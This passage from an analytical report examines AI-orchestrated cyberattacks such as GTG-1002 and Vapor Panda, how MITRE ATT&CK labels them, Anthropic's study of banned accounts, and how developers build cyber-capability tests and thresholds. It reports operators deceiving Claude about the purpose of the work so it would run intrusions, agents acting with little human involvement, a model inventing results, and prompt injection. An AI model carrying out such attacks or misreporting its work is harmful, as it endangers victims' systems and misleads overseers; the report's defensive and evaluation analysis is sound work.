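The last column matters most for phase-based frameworks, because a stage that needs someone's approval has a real boundary, much like a handover between people. By this measure, Vapor Panda's campaign came closest to continuous operation, although its operator was clearly involved. The system Google reported in November needed less direction for each step, but the part known to have run by itself followed a linear sequence.

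Autonomy and interleaving are therefore separate matters, and a single scale from "assisted" to "autonomous" is a poor guide to whether the stages fit.

### What the investigators could see

Anthropic can see the instructions people give Claude and the model's replies in detail, but it can see less of what happened on victims' networks, and none of the work that attackers gave to other companies' models. The Mexican attackers used both Claude and ChatGPT, so neither developer's records would have contained the whole operation. Irregular points out that even a complete set of requests can look like ordinary security work until somebody reads them in sequence.

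Google and CrowdStrike had a different kind of access, because attackers had left their own servers exposed. CrowdStrike recovered transcripts of the work of Vapor Panda's agents from the computer that controlled them. Such transcripts are better evidence of who decided what than traces on a victim's network, where an agent's commands and a person's may look the same. But they come from attackers careless enough to expose them, and more careful groups may use agents differently.

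Investigators are also more likely to recognise agents that work fast. Anthropic cited the rate of requests as proof that a model was acting autonomously, and Google and the FBI describe attacks that leave conspicuous traces. Investigators could mistake a slow agent for a person and not count it. CrowdStrike counted about 45 attacks with agents in September 2026 and 126 in October, shortly before the month ended. Better detection could explain some of the rise, but the spread of freely available software makes a real increase likely.

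Outside confirmation is only partial. CrowdStrike cited no government or victim that had confirmed its findings on Vapor Panda, according to the website Bot Mutiny (2026). Zorz (2026) reports in *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* that Kaspersky, another security company, has also described AI-driven attacks by Chinese-linked hackers. The FBI's alert adds a government's authority, but its footnotes attribute much of the detail to earlier reports.

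Most of these companies also sell AI or protection against it. Google announced its warning together with an AI-based defence service, and Anthropic recommended that security teams use AI. This commercial interest is a reason to treat phrases such as "the era of autonomous attacks" with caution. It casts less doubt on the basic facts about GTG-1002, because Anthropic had to admit that attackers had misused its product for espionage and that the product had invented results.

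Hardly any of this evidence lets an outsider reconstruct the order of events in a single intrusion. The FBI sorted its observations into a table of "ATT&CK phases", with separate rows for scouting before and after the break-in. Because the table combines many attacks by different groups, it shows that the labels fit the agents' actions but not how often the agents returned to an earlier phase. Anthropic ran into a related problem when it compared GTG-1002 with other misuse of its models. It said the campaign differed in how an agent orchestrated the techniques, not in how many there were.

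## Can ATT&CK record what sets autonomous attackers apart?

ATT&CK can label nearly every action an AI agent takes during an intrusion, but it probably still has no entry for orchestration, the decisions that join those actions into one operation. Anthropic's staff reported this gap after mapping a year of attackers' use of Claude to ATT&CK. It is less clear that MITRE should add an entry, because people have always orchestrated their own intrusions and ATT&CK has no label for that either.

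### A year of banned accounts

Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. These were the banned accounts for which it had enough detail to identify techniques. Its staff summarised what each account holder had used Claude for, identified the techniques in the summary and matched them to version 18 of ATT&CK, the current version at the time. They counted 13,873 observations, which covered 482 techniques and sub-techniques and all 14 tactics in that version.

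An observation here may be a request for help rather than something an attacker did to a victim. A request for a data-stealing program, for example, could count as data collection even if nobody ran the program. The most common use of Claude was writing malware (560 accounts, or 67%). Attackers also often wanted help disguising malicious files (65%), collecting data from compromised computers (56%) and impairing defences (55%).

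Far fewer attackers used Claude inside a victim's network. Only 54 accounts (6.5%) used it for lateral movement to other machines. Guru and colleagues conclude that most attackers use AI to prepare and only a minority rely on it to adapt to conditions in a live network.

The dataset also seems to leave out repetition. Its 13,873 observations across 832 accounts average about 16.7 per account, close to the median of 16 distinct techniques, so each observation probably means that an account used a technique at least once. If so, the data would not show the order of events or whether an attacker scouted a network once or ten times.

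### Why the risk score adds instead of multiplying

Guru and colleagues also ranked the accounts by how worrying they were, using an AI Risk Enablement Score that runs from 0 to 100. The score combines the user's threat profile, the model's contribution to the harm the user asked for, and the observed or potential impact.

Traditional formulas for cyber risk multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so a zero in any one makes the whole score zero. That makes sense for predicting whether an attack will succeed, because an attack that lacks an essential ingredient fails. Guru and colleagues wanted to know which accounts defenders should look at first, so they add the components instead, and a zero in one doesn't cancel the others. Two of their examples would score zero under multiplication. One is a beginner who experiments with a coding agent and, without meaning any harm, ends up with an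 attack program that can spread by itself. The other is an attacker who uses Claude to build working malware but has no known victim.

The made-up figures below show the difference. Each of the three components runs from 0 to 1 and has equal weight, and both results are out of 100.

| Hypothetical account | Threat profile | Model's contribution | Impact | Multiplied | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
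| Beginner who builds an attack program by accident | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 60 |
| Determined attacker with no known victim | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Middling criminal with a few victims | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 22 | 60 |

Adding keeps the first two accounts from being overlooked, but it gives all three the same score even though they call for quite different responses. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that their score measures how concerning a case is and doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

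### What the high-risk accounts had in common

The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Better detection may explain part of the rise, as Guru and colleagues accept. The scores themselves probably rose less than the jump suggests, because a modest increase can move many accounts past the medium-risk threshold. If the scores in both periods followed bell curves of equal width, the average account in the second period would have scored higher than about 72% of accounts in the first.

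Attackers' requests changed only slightly. The median number of techniques stayed at 16, and the most popular techniques remained much the same. The use of Claude to find accounts inside a compromised network rose by 8.9%, and its use for automated data theft by 6.2%. Its use for building malware and other tools fell by 12%, and for phishing by 8.6%.

Accounts that used more techniques were not much riskier. The correlation between the number of techniques and the risk score was 0.27, so the number of techniques statistically accounts for only about 7% (0.27 squared) of the variation in scores.

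Technical skill was about as weak a guide, with a correlation of 0.28 after Guru and colleagues removed skill from the score to avoid comparing it partly with itself. The least skilled attackers used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20, according to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a shorter companion piece. A novice with a capable model can evidently cover almost as much of ATT&CK as an expert. Whether attackers used a chat window, a direct software connection to the model, or Claude Code, which 80% of them used, also made no measurable difference.

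The techniques an attacker used were a better indicator of risk than the number of techniques. The 54 accounts that used Claude for lateral movement had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. Logging in to other machines remotely, extracting stored passwords and packaging stolen data were three to five times as common among the highest-risk accounts as among all accounts.

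Some of this link probably comes from how the score is calculated. Guru and colleagues describe lateral movement as one of the most heavily weighted activities in their scoring, so using Claude for it would in itself raise an account's score. When they removed technical skill from the score, the top six accounts stayed in the same order. Removing lateral movement in the same way would show how much of the nearly ten-point gap remains.

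Anthropic's selection of accounts could also have lowered the correlation of 0.27. An account presumably attracts attention either because its owner tries many techniques or because a few of the requests are alarming. Accounts with few techniques and little risk would then tend to be missing from the sample, and including them would have strengthened the correlation. The number of techniques may therefore be a somewhat better guide to risk among attackers in general than among those Anthropic banned.

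### GTG-1002's ordinary profile

Guru and colleagues' main evidence for a gap in ATT&CK is GTG-1002, the espionage group whose AI agents did most of the hands-on work between human approvals. The group received the maximum risk score of 100 but used only 30 techniques across 13 tactics. Dozens of medium-risk accounts had comparable profiles, and several low-risk accounts used more than 30 techniques.

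All 13,873 observations fitted existing ATT&CK categories. But Guru and colleagues say ATT&CK had no entry for the way GTG-1002's agents chained the techniques together, decided in real time what to do next and carried out the steps themselves. They recommend adding "cross-cutting categories" to ATT&CK for agentic and autonomous behaviour that links several techniques. Anthropic has begun discussing such changes with MITRE and is meanwhile developing its own ways to detect patterns of misuse that ATT&CK doesn't capture well.

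Anyone can check that the label is missing by reading the catalogue, without relying on the risk score or any statistics. Guru and colleagues also argue that orchestration explains why GTG-1002 was the riskiest attacker Anthropic had seen, but the evidence for that explanation is much weaker.

The score combines orchestration with other factors. GTG-1002 was a state-sponsored group that had broken into government targets, so it would probably have scored high on threat profile and impact even if people had typed every command. Anthropic also appears to have designed the score after investigating the campaign. The result of 100 therefore reflects Anthropic's existing judgement that the case was exceptional, and can hardly confirm that judgement independently.

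A count of techniques is also one of the crudest summaries of an ATT&CK profile. GTG-1002's techniques included remote logins, attacks on services running on other machines, and packing up stolen data. Two of these three belong to a set of techniques that was several times more common among the highest-risk accounts, so an analyst who looked at which techniques GTG-1002 used would have had some warning that the count did not give. Guru and colleagues say that the type of tactic could not explain the group's risk either, but the comparison they describe in most detail is between counts. A fairer test of what orchestration added would compare GTG-1002 with attackers who used the same techniques without an agent in charge.

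The method may also partly explain why every observation fit a label. Anthropic's staff searched the summaries for behaviour to match with ATT&CK, so they could have left out actions with no obvious match. The fit is good evidence that ATT&CK's labels apply to AI-assisted attacks, but weaker evidence that they cover everything attackers do.

Some of the missing behaviours go beyond what GTG-1002 did. Guru and colleagues mention autonomous target selection and execution with no human intervention, but people chose GTG-1002's targets and approved its main transitions. The argument about these behaviours is therefore partly a forecast. Vapor Panda's campaign in October 2026 made it harder to dismiss GTG-1002 as a one-off, though a person chose the targets in that campaign too.

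All the accounts also come from one company. If an attacker used another developer's model too, as in the Mexican breach, the dataset covers only part of the operation and may understate the attacker's capability.

### The argument that attackers have hardly changed

Brian Donohue of the security company Red Canary argued in October 2025 that attackers' behaviour barely changes. That was a month before Anthropic made GTG-1002 public and eight months before its study of the 832 accounts. In the abstract of his talk, published in MITRE's *ATT&CKcon 6.0* (2025), Donohue wrote that attackers have relied for years on "the same small set of techniques", and that new technologies, uneven visibility and the security industry's fascination with novelty create an "illusion of change". He advised concentrating on the techniques that attackers have used most, because the past predicts the future well.

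Others have since applied similar reasoning to AI. THE Journal's *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (2026) reports that research published around the Black Hat conference in August 2026 found AI was making attacks faster and more numerous without replacing the methods defenders already faced. The abstract of a 2026 session at the ONE Conference, a Dutch security event, describes attackers using language models to improve existing tactics rather than invent new ones, though it also mentions early signs of automation by agents. CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers took much the same view of Vapor Panda.

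An intrusion at a Mexican water utility shows how much speed alone can matter. It was part of the wider breach of Mexican government bodies in which the attackers used Claude and ChatGPT. Dragos, a company that protects industrial systems, examined the intrusion at the utility, and its *AI in the Breach* dates the wider breach to between December 2025 and February 2026. WaterISAC's *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* reports that the attacker had shown no expertise in the systems that control physical equipment, but found and pursued a route towards them within hours of getting into the utility's ordinary computers. WaterISAC, which shares security information among water utilities, considered AI-enabled attacks "not yet autonomous or highly sophisticated", but said that they already made common weaknesses easier and faster to exploit. The second part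 of that judgement still holds, but the first no longer fits the most automated attacks that Google and CrowdStrike described in October and November 2026.

Anthropic's own data give Donohue considerable support. The most common techniques hardly changed over the year, and every observation matched an existing ATT&CK entry. A defence that reliably stops a stolen password from working will stop an agent as well as a person, so much of what defenders have learned from older attacks should remain useful.

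But Donohue measured change by tracking ATT&CK techniques over time, and this method can't detect a change in orchestration. If agents took over every decision in every intrusion tomorrow and used exactly the techniques people use today, the technique counts would stay the same. Stable counts are evidence that attackers do the same kinds of things, but not of who decides to do them or how quickly one action leads to another.

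The labels are also broad enough to hide changes in how attackers use a technique. At the same conference, Billy Purnell of Lloyds Banking Group argued that most organisations stop at techniques and so miss procedures, the specific ways attackers carry out those techniques. Purnell proposed a common format for procedures and a graph-based store of them. This would help defenders who need to know exactly what to look for, but it wouldn't fully close the gap that Guru and colleagues describe, because even a precise description of each step doesn't show whether a person or an agent chose the next one.

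### What MITRE added in versions 19 and 20

MITRE released version 19 of ATT&CK on 28 April 2026, five weeks before Anthropic published its study. Guru and colleagues had used version 18, so their mapping did not include the new entries, several of which deal with AI. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Techniques : Enterprise ATT&CK Changelog* describes the technique Query Public AI Services, in which attackers ask a chatbot or similar service to gather and analyse public information about possible targets. Another technique, Generate Content, covers fake job advertisements, forged documents, cloned voices and other deceptive material, made with or without AI. Its description excludes malicious code, which belongs under an older technique for developing capabilities.

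Neither entry covers an agent that runs an intrusion. The first concerns research and the second deception, and in both the attacker could be a person who reads the model's answer and then decides what to do. The security company Positive Technologies explained the reasoning in *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update* (2026), saying that MITRE classifies behaviour, not tools, and that AI makes attacks faster and cheaper while the underlying actions stay the same.

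MITRE recorded GTG-1002 as a campaign in ATT&CK version 19. Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Campaigns : Enterprise ATT&CK Changelog* lists it as the "Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign" and describes agents that worked "with minimal human involvement". The information about orchestration is in the entry's name and description, so someone who compares campaigns only by their techniques will miss it.

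Version 20 followed in October, with five more enterprise techniques and four more sub-techniques than MITRE had counted in April. MITRE described some of the additions as "AI-focused and AI-enabled". Rees's *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix*, a study aid that reproduces the catalogue, marks direct and indirect prompt injection as among them. In direct prompt injection, an attacker gives an AI system instructions meant to make it misbehave. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides the instructions in something the system will read, such as a web page or an e-mail.

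| Entry | Version | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Query Public AI Services | 19 | Using AI to research targets |
| Generate Content | 19 | Producing deceptive material, with or without AI |
| GTG-1002's campaign | 19 | An operation that agents largely carried out, in a written description |
| Direct and indirect prompt injection | 20 | Manipulating an AI system through its instructions or its reading matter |
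| Breach of Mexican government systems | 20 | A campaign that MITRE calls "AI-assisted" |

Prompt injection is a way of misusing an AI system, which is different from letting one direct an attack. GTG-1002's operators arguably did both, since they deceived Claude about the purpose of the work and then let it choose most of the individual actions. A label for the deception would not record that Claude made those choices.

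ATT&CK probably has no entry for orchestration yet, though the evidence isn't conclusive. None of the techniques that Rees lists under the first eight of the 15 tactics, from Reconnaissance to Defense Impairment, is about orchestration. Those eight include Resource Development and Execution, two of the most likely places for an entry, but not Command and Control, another plausible place. MITRE's summary of the October release doesn't mention orchestration either.

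### Whether orchestration should have a label

MITRE now adds a technique only if someone has observed it in real operations, not just in a laboratory, and no existing entry covers it. These rules are stricter than its design paper, which allowed some exceptions. Orchestration by agents meets the first requirement, with GTG-1002 and Vapor Panda as examples.

The rule about existing entries is a bigger obstacle. ATT&CK already has entries for obtaining access to an AI model and for most of the actions the agent then takes, and building the scaffolding plausibly counts as developing a capability. That leaves only the agent's decisions about what to do next, which human intruders also make in every attack. MITRE would have to explain why such decisions deserve an entry only when a model makes them.

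Orchestration also fits badly into ATT&CK's structure. ATT&CK files each technique under the tactic, or goal, it serves, but an agent uses orchestration to pursue all the goals at once. MITRE could list orchestration under every tactic, but analysts could not then use the tactic to identify what the attacker was trying to achieve. This is presumably why Guru and colleagues ask for categories that cut across the tactics. Such categories would be a new kind of entry, which is a bigger change than adding a technique under an existing tactic.

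Defenders may also be unable to tell when such a label applies, because an agent's commands can look like a person's. But analysts already infer an intruder's purpose from context when they assign an ATT&CK tactic to an action, and they could similarly infer an agent's involvement, for example from the speed of the commands. The inference would be less reliable for slow agents, and a missing label could mean that a person was in charge or that an agent went undetected.

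An Attack Flow diagram could, without any new label, show each time an intruder returns to scouting. But the same diagram could describe a patient person or an agent. The difference matters to defenders because, after they block one route, they have much less time before the next attempt if the intruder is an agent.

A single yes-or-no label for AI orchestration would lose much of this practical value. It would apply equally to GTG-1002 and Vapor Panda, even though a defender might be able to use the pause before one of GTG-1002's approvals but could not count on such a pause with Vapor Panda.

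## How are tests of dangerous cyber capability built?

To build these tests, developers usually start with an attack they want to prevent. They divide the attack into stages, judge where an AI model would help the attacker most, and give the model tasks that resemble those stages. If the model scores well enough, they apply stronger safeguards. Many developers take the stages from the kill chain or ATT&CK, so a mistake in how those frameworks divide an operation can carry over into the tests.

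### From a feared attack to a safeguard

Building a test begins with a threat model, which describes who might attack, what they might attack, how they would do it and how much damage would follow. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, developers typically start with the worst outcomes and look at past attacks such as NotPetya, a destructive program that spread around the world in 2017. They then list the attacker's skills and resources, the flaws the attacker would exploit and the stages of the attack. They also look for bottlenecks, which are the stages that most often stop or slow an attacker.

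Suppose a developer is worried about a small criminal group that wants to lock a hospital's records and demand a ransom. The group can find hospitals and send convincing e-mails, but nobody in it can write the program to lock the records. Writing that program is the bottleneck, so the developer tests its model on programming tasks of similar difficulty. The developer has already set a capability threshold, a level of ability at which it has said it will apply stronger safeguards. If the results suggest the model has reached the threshold, the developer might train the model to refuse more requests, watch accounts more closely or offer the model only to customers it has vetted.

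Each step in this reasoning depends on the one before. If criminals can cheaply rent a program that locks records, then the difficulty of writing one wasn't limiting them, and a model could complete every task without making them more dangerous.

The most common type of task is the capture-the-flag task, a self-contained security puzzle in which the solver has to retrieve a hidden string. It is easy to score because the model either finds the string or doesn't. A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which a model can attempt a whole attack. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes two ranges used by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), one with 32 steps and one with seven. Developers also ask models questions about security, have experts probe them, and run trials that compare how people perform with and without AI.

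The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to combine several kinds of evidence. It lists five abilities that would be strong signs of danger: planning attacks, finding and exploiting unknown flaws, writing complex malware, gaining higher permissions inside a system, and attacking a well-defended target without human help. Only the last is a complete operation; the others are parts of one. The Forum concedes that it is still unclear which combination of results would show that a model has reached a threshold.

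### Google DeepMind's bottleneck analysis

A hospital or bank can't tell what to defend from a model's high score on a security puzzle. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tried to make such scores more useful by linking them to the time, money and effort an attacker needs. Their paper is the clearest published account of a test built around the stages of an attack. They argue that the main danger is a steep drop in the time, money or effort needed for stages that used to be beyond most attackers.

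They started with more than 12,000 cases of attackers trying to use AI, recorded by Google's Threat Intelligence Group. Many of their examples are modest, such as researching a publicly known flaw or making a fraudulent e-mail more persuasive. As in Anthropic's study of banned accounts, a case may be a request for help, so the total is not a count of attacks.

Using these cases and databases of past incidents, Rodriguez and colleagues selected seven typical attack chains that were common, harmful and likely to benefit from AI:

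- phishing, which uses deceptive messages;
- malware, including ransomware;
- denial of service, which overwhelms a service with traffic;
- man-in-the-middle attacks, which secretly intercept communications;
- SQL injection, which tampers with the requests a website sends to its database;
- cross-site scripting, which plants malicious code in web pages that other people visit;
- zero-day attacks, which exploit flaws that the software's maker doesn't know about.

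Most of these are methods of attack, not complete operations. An agent could use several against one victim and switch when one failed, but the list includes no chain in which an agent does this.

Rodriguez and colleagues looked for the bottlenecks by analysing detailed reports of past intrusions and surveying ten of Google's offensive security specialists. The survey covered thirteen major attacks from 2010 onwards, including Stuxnet, WannaCry and the 2013 breach at Target. For each stage of an attack, the specialists estimated how many days of work and how much money a typical Google security expert would need to repeat it without AI. Rodriguez and colleagues converted the days into dollars and counted a stage as a bottleneck if it made up at least 10% of the total cost.

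| Kill chain stage | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck (of 13) | Average share of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19% |
| Weaponization | 9 | 36% |
| Delivery | 4 | 8% |
| Exploitation | 4 | 10% |
| Installation | 2 | 3% |
| Command and control | 3 | 6% |
| Actions on objectives | 5 | 18% |

In an attack with these average shares, halving the cost of weaponization would cut the total cost by 18%, while making installation free would cut it by only 3%. A developer with limited time for testing therefore has good reason to test weaponization first.

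The averages depend heavily on a few cases, though. Without SolarWinds, a 2020 espionage campaign that spread through a compromised software update, the average share for actions on objectives falls from about 18% to 11%. If the averages weight all thirteen attacks equally, that stage must have made up about 97% of the estimated cost of SolarWinds. For such an attack, a tester learns little from knowing that the last stage is the bottleneck, because that stage is so broad.

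Rodriguez and colleagues at DeepMind compare their method to measuring inflation. They propose to track the cost of a basket of attacks, as economists track the price of a basket of goods. But a basket chosen beforehand misses some of the savings when shoppers switch to products that have become cheaper, and attackers can switch too. If agents made scouting almost free, an attacker could look for an easy way into thousands of organisations instead of paying to develop a new way into one. Weaponization would then matter less, and a basket of past attacks would underestimate how much AI had cut costs. Rodriguez and colleagues expect attackers to adapt and plan to keep updating the basket, but they can only add changes that somebody has noticed.

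#### The fifty tasks

According to the third version of the DeepMind paper, its 50 tasks came from the private library of Pattern Labs, an outside company now called Irregular. The first two versions instead described 50 new challenges, and Flynn, Rodriguez and Popa (2025), in *Evaluating potential cybersecurity threats of advanced AI*, also wrote that DeepMind had created the benchmark. Keeping the tasks private makes it less likely that a model saw the answers during training. But DeepMind apparently picked tasks that suited its bottlenecks from an existing collection instead of designing each task for a bottleneck, so the link between the analysis and the test is looser than the announcement suggested.

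Rodriguez and colleagues gave the 50 tasks to an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, which solved 11. It solved six of the ten tasks at the two easiest levels, four of the 28 medium tasks and one of the 12 hard ones. They also grouped the results by skill. The counts below are the only ones that fit both the published percentages and the totals, assuming each task belonged to only one group.

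| Skill | Success rate | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Operational security, such as avoiding detection | 40% | 6 of 15 |
| Malware development | 30% | 3 of 10 |
| Information gathering and reconnaissance | 11% | 1 of 9 |
| Exploiting software flaws | 6% | 1 of 16 |

One more success would have doubled either of the two lowest scores, so the differences between the skills are uncertain. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that the model did best at operational security because those tasks required fewer long sequences of perfectly written commands. If so, the scores partly reflect the tasks' format as well as how much AI would help at each stage.

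The model could issue only 30 commands per task. It often got stuck trying small variations of an approach that had failed, and the limit left it little chance to recover. At the rate CrowdStrike recorded for Vapor Panda's agents in 2026, 30 commands would take 72 seconds. A test this short can show whether a model has a skill, but it can show little about whether the model can change its approach over several hours.

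The scores also don't directly measure an attacker's costs. Rodriguez and colleagues propose measuring how long a model takes and how easily it can repeat a task against other targets, and they include a heat map of possible savings at each stage. But the results they give for each skill are success rates, so somebody has to judge how much money an attacker would save with a model that solves one reconnaissance task in nine.

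They concluded that Gemini 2.0 Flash would mainly help attackers work faster and on a larger scale, rather than give them breakthrough abilities. That judgement is long out of date, but the method isn't tied to any particular model. They also criticised existing tests for concentrating on exploiting flaws and neglecting how attackers hide and keep their access, a gap that would have been harder to notice without a list of stages.

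### Measuring uplift

In its simplest form, uplift is the difference between two success rates:

uplift = success rate with the AI system − success rate without it

The AI safety organisation SaferAI makes a similar comparison in its risk models, which use ATT&CK to divide an attack into steps and estimate a probability of success for each. If a model raises attackers' success rate at an essential step from 20% to 50%, and the rest of the attack stays the same, 2.5 times as many attempts will succeed. This result is closer to what a developer needs to know than a raw test score, but it relies on estimated probabilities, and the other steps may not stay the same once an agent carries out all of them.

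The answer also depends on which tools people are assumed to have without the new model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets the company's thresholds, tracks dangers that people could not create with the tools of about 2021. A developer could instead compare a new model with whatever AI attackers can already download. A model may add a great deal to the tools of 2021 but very little to a free model released last month. The older baseline shows how much AI as a whole has changed the danger, while the newer one shows how much a particular release would change it.

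#### People with a chatbot

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) measured uplift directly in a randomised trial. The team at RAND, a research organisation, ran the trial for the UK's AI Security Institute between September 2025 and January 2026. The 157 participants ranged from novices to people with technical skills, and they attempted three attack chains made up of linked tasks. Half could use leading models of 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and the other half had no AI.

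On the easiest chain, the completion rate was 18 percentage points higher with AI for novices and 5 points higher for technical participants. Hardly anyone completed the harder chains, with or without AI. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI. Most of these differences were not statistically significant, so they could be due to chance.

With about 78 people in each group and a completion rate near 50%, the margin of error on the difference between groups would be roughly 16 percentage points, and wider for novices alone. The trial is therefore too small to rule out either no uplift or quite a large uplift for novices on the easiest chain.

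AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift and think the models gave people some basic skills and the motivation to continue. Dividing each chain into steps was useful here because a single score for the whole chain would have hidden this pattern.

The models' safeguards also affected the results. Half of the participants with AI had requests refused, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups. Developers often test models without safeguards to measure their maximum capability. A trial with safeguards estimates what ordinary users can get from a model, which may be much less.

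#### The same challenges with an agent

A few months later, RAND gave the same challenges to an agent, Claude Code running Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*). The agent solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers included no meaningful security knowledge in their instructions and stepped in only to deal with processes that had stopped responding. People in the earlier trial had failed at the harder challenges even with eight hours and a chatbot.

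No novices took part in this second study. Its title rests on the inference that anyone who can install Claude Code could give it similar instructions. That seems reasonable, although a real novice might not notice that a process had stopped, or know what to do about it. The study also used newer models and ran them as agents instead of as chatbots, so it can't show which change mattered more.

A test of an agent alone does not measure uplift, because it has no comparison group working without AI. Here, the earlier trial provides one. If almost nobody without AI could complete the harder chains, and a novice with an agent now can, the uplift on those chains is close to 100 percentage points. The null result in January and the success in April are compatible, but a developer who relied on the January result would have badly underestimated what an agent could do in April.

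Sperisen and colleagues also saw one model use progress that another model had already made on the target. A tester could easily mistake this for a faster attack. This also means an agent can start partway through the stages, using access that an earlier intruder left behind.

The line between an AI helping a person and acting alone is blurry. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) analyses 2,299 chat messages between competitors and an AI assistant. Many teams planned to work with the assistant but handed it whole tasks under time pressure. How much this helped depended strongly on the team's expertise. A trial meant to measure assistance may therefore measure delegation instead, and its results may vary with how well participants delegate.

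Only trials with people show who benefits and at what point, but they take months, and the models may be out of date when the results appear. Tests of agents alone are cheap enough to run on every new model. They also provide more direct evidence about continuous operation, because no person decides when to move to the next task, but only if the test itself doesn't divide the operation into separate tasks.

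### The thresholds

According to the Frontier Model Forum, most developers' thresholds are variations on two dangers: a model that significantly helps people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and a model that can carry out a complete attack by itself. Measuring the first, called uplift, requires comparing how people perform with and without the model, while a test of an agent alone can provide evidence for the second.

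The table summarises the thresholds of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. OpenAI's wording comes from its own framework, and the other two companies' wording comes from the Forum's comparison of its members. The newest benchmarks in that comparison date from 2025, so Anthropic and Google may have changed their wording since.

| Developer and level | What the model could do | Part of an operation or all of it? |
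|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Remove obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Either |
| OpenAI, Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a novel attack from start to finish when given only a broad goal | Either |
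| Anthropic, Cyber Operations | Significantly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks, for example by finding unknown flaws, writing complex malware or orchestrating large intrusions that are hard to detect | Examples of both |
| Google, Cyber uplift level 1 | Help with high-impact attacks enough to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale | Neither, because it is about harm |

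Either of two abilities is enough to meet OpenAI's thresholds. A model that is excellent at finding flaws could reach Critical without moving through a network, and so could a model that runs novel attacks from start to finish but is mediocre at finding flaws. The two models would have the same rating but call for rather different safeguards. In the Forum's comparison, Meta labels the two abilities separately, with one threshold for automatically compromising a well-protected company network and another for finding and exploiting unknown flaws before defenders can fix them.

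Of the three, only Anthropic's wording mentions orchestration by name, which fits the conclusion its staff later drew from GTG-1002. Google's wording avoids choosing between stages and whole operations, but it requires a longer chain of reasoning from testers, who have to get from a score to a cost and then to expected harm.

These thresholds are all set in words rather than test scores. Terms such as "significantly", "many" and "severe" leave room for judgement, and the Forum acknowledges that developers have no shared definition of significant uplift. It adds that developers generally set no thresholds for how skilled, well-funded groups might use a model. This omission is awkward because GTG-1002 and Vapor Panda were both state-backed.

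### The evidence for OpenAI's first Critical rating

OpenAI's tests changed quickly as its models improved. GPT-5 scored 27% on the company's capture-the-flag tasks in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% that November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model it treated as High. By September it had retired those tasks because the newest models scored too well for the tasks to tell them apart.

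That month OpenAI rated a model Critical for the first time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the evidence, most of which concerns finding and exploiting flaws:

- Six automated benchmarks covered analysing software, finding flaws in it and turning flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100% on one of them, but OpenAI thought that the model might have seen some of the flaws in training. It built a new version with recently disclosed flaws, and Astra far outperformed its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on that too.
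- OpenAI's own experts gave Astra a web browser and an operating system to attack, and supervised it without offering ideas. It broke into the browser after 29 hours, but that version lacked some of the usual protections. Adapting the attack to the official version took 12 more hours. With the operating system, it gained higher permissions within 12 hours.
- Irregular, the company whose tasks DeepMind had used, tested Astra on 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for its predecessor.

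All of this evidence concerns the first half of the Critical threshold, about unknown flaws. There is much less public evidence on the second half, about novel attacks from start to finish. Irregular's ten long attack scenarios come closest to testing it. Astra solved nine of them at least once, with an average success rate of 59%. Solving a scenario at least once matters more when nobody is watching the attacker, who can then try again, while the average success rate matters more when one failed attempt may alert a defender.

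Either half is enough, so OpenAI didn't need strong evidence for both. Even the first half required some judgement. Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges in its set of 226. But OpenAI's experts saw Astra break into a hardened browser and operating system. It is debatable whether this amounts to "many" well-defended critical systems, but it makes sense to err on the side of caution when deciding on safeguards.

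The focus on new flaws has some support in DeepMind's survey, where weaponization was the most expensive stage on average. But the intrusions of 2025 and 2026 suggest that a model can be dangerous without being able to find and weaponize new flaws. GTG-1002's campaign came five months before OpenAI treated any of its own models as High in cyber capability. The comparison isn't exact, because GTG-1002 used Anthropic's model and relied on human approvals. Still, a developer that tested only whether a model can find new flaws could easily overlook the danger of one that is good at combining known ones.

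Irregular's results also show how quickly a profile of AI's strengths at each stage of an attack can go out of date. Its shorter tasks for Astra covered much the same types of challenge as DeepMind's. In 2025, Gemini 2.0 Flash was best at operational security, which includes evading detection, and worst at exploiting flaws. In 2026, Astra's success rate was 100% at finding and exploiting flaws and 52% at evasion. The two models faced different tasks, so their scores aren't directly comparable. But a defender who had used the 2025 results to decide which stages AI would affect first could have chosen badly.

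#### When a test became an intrusion

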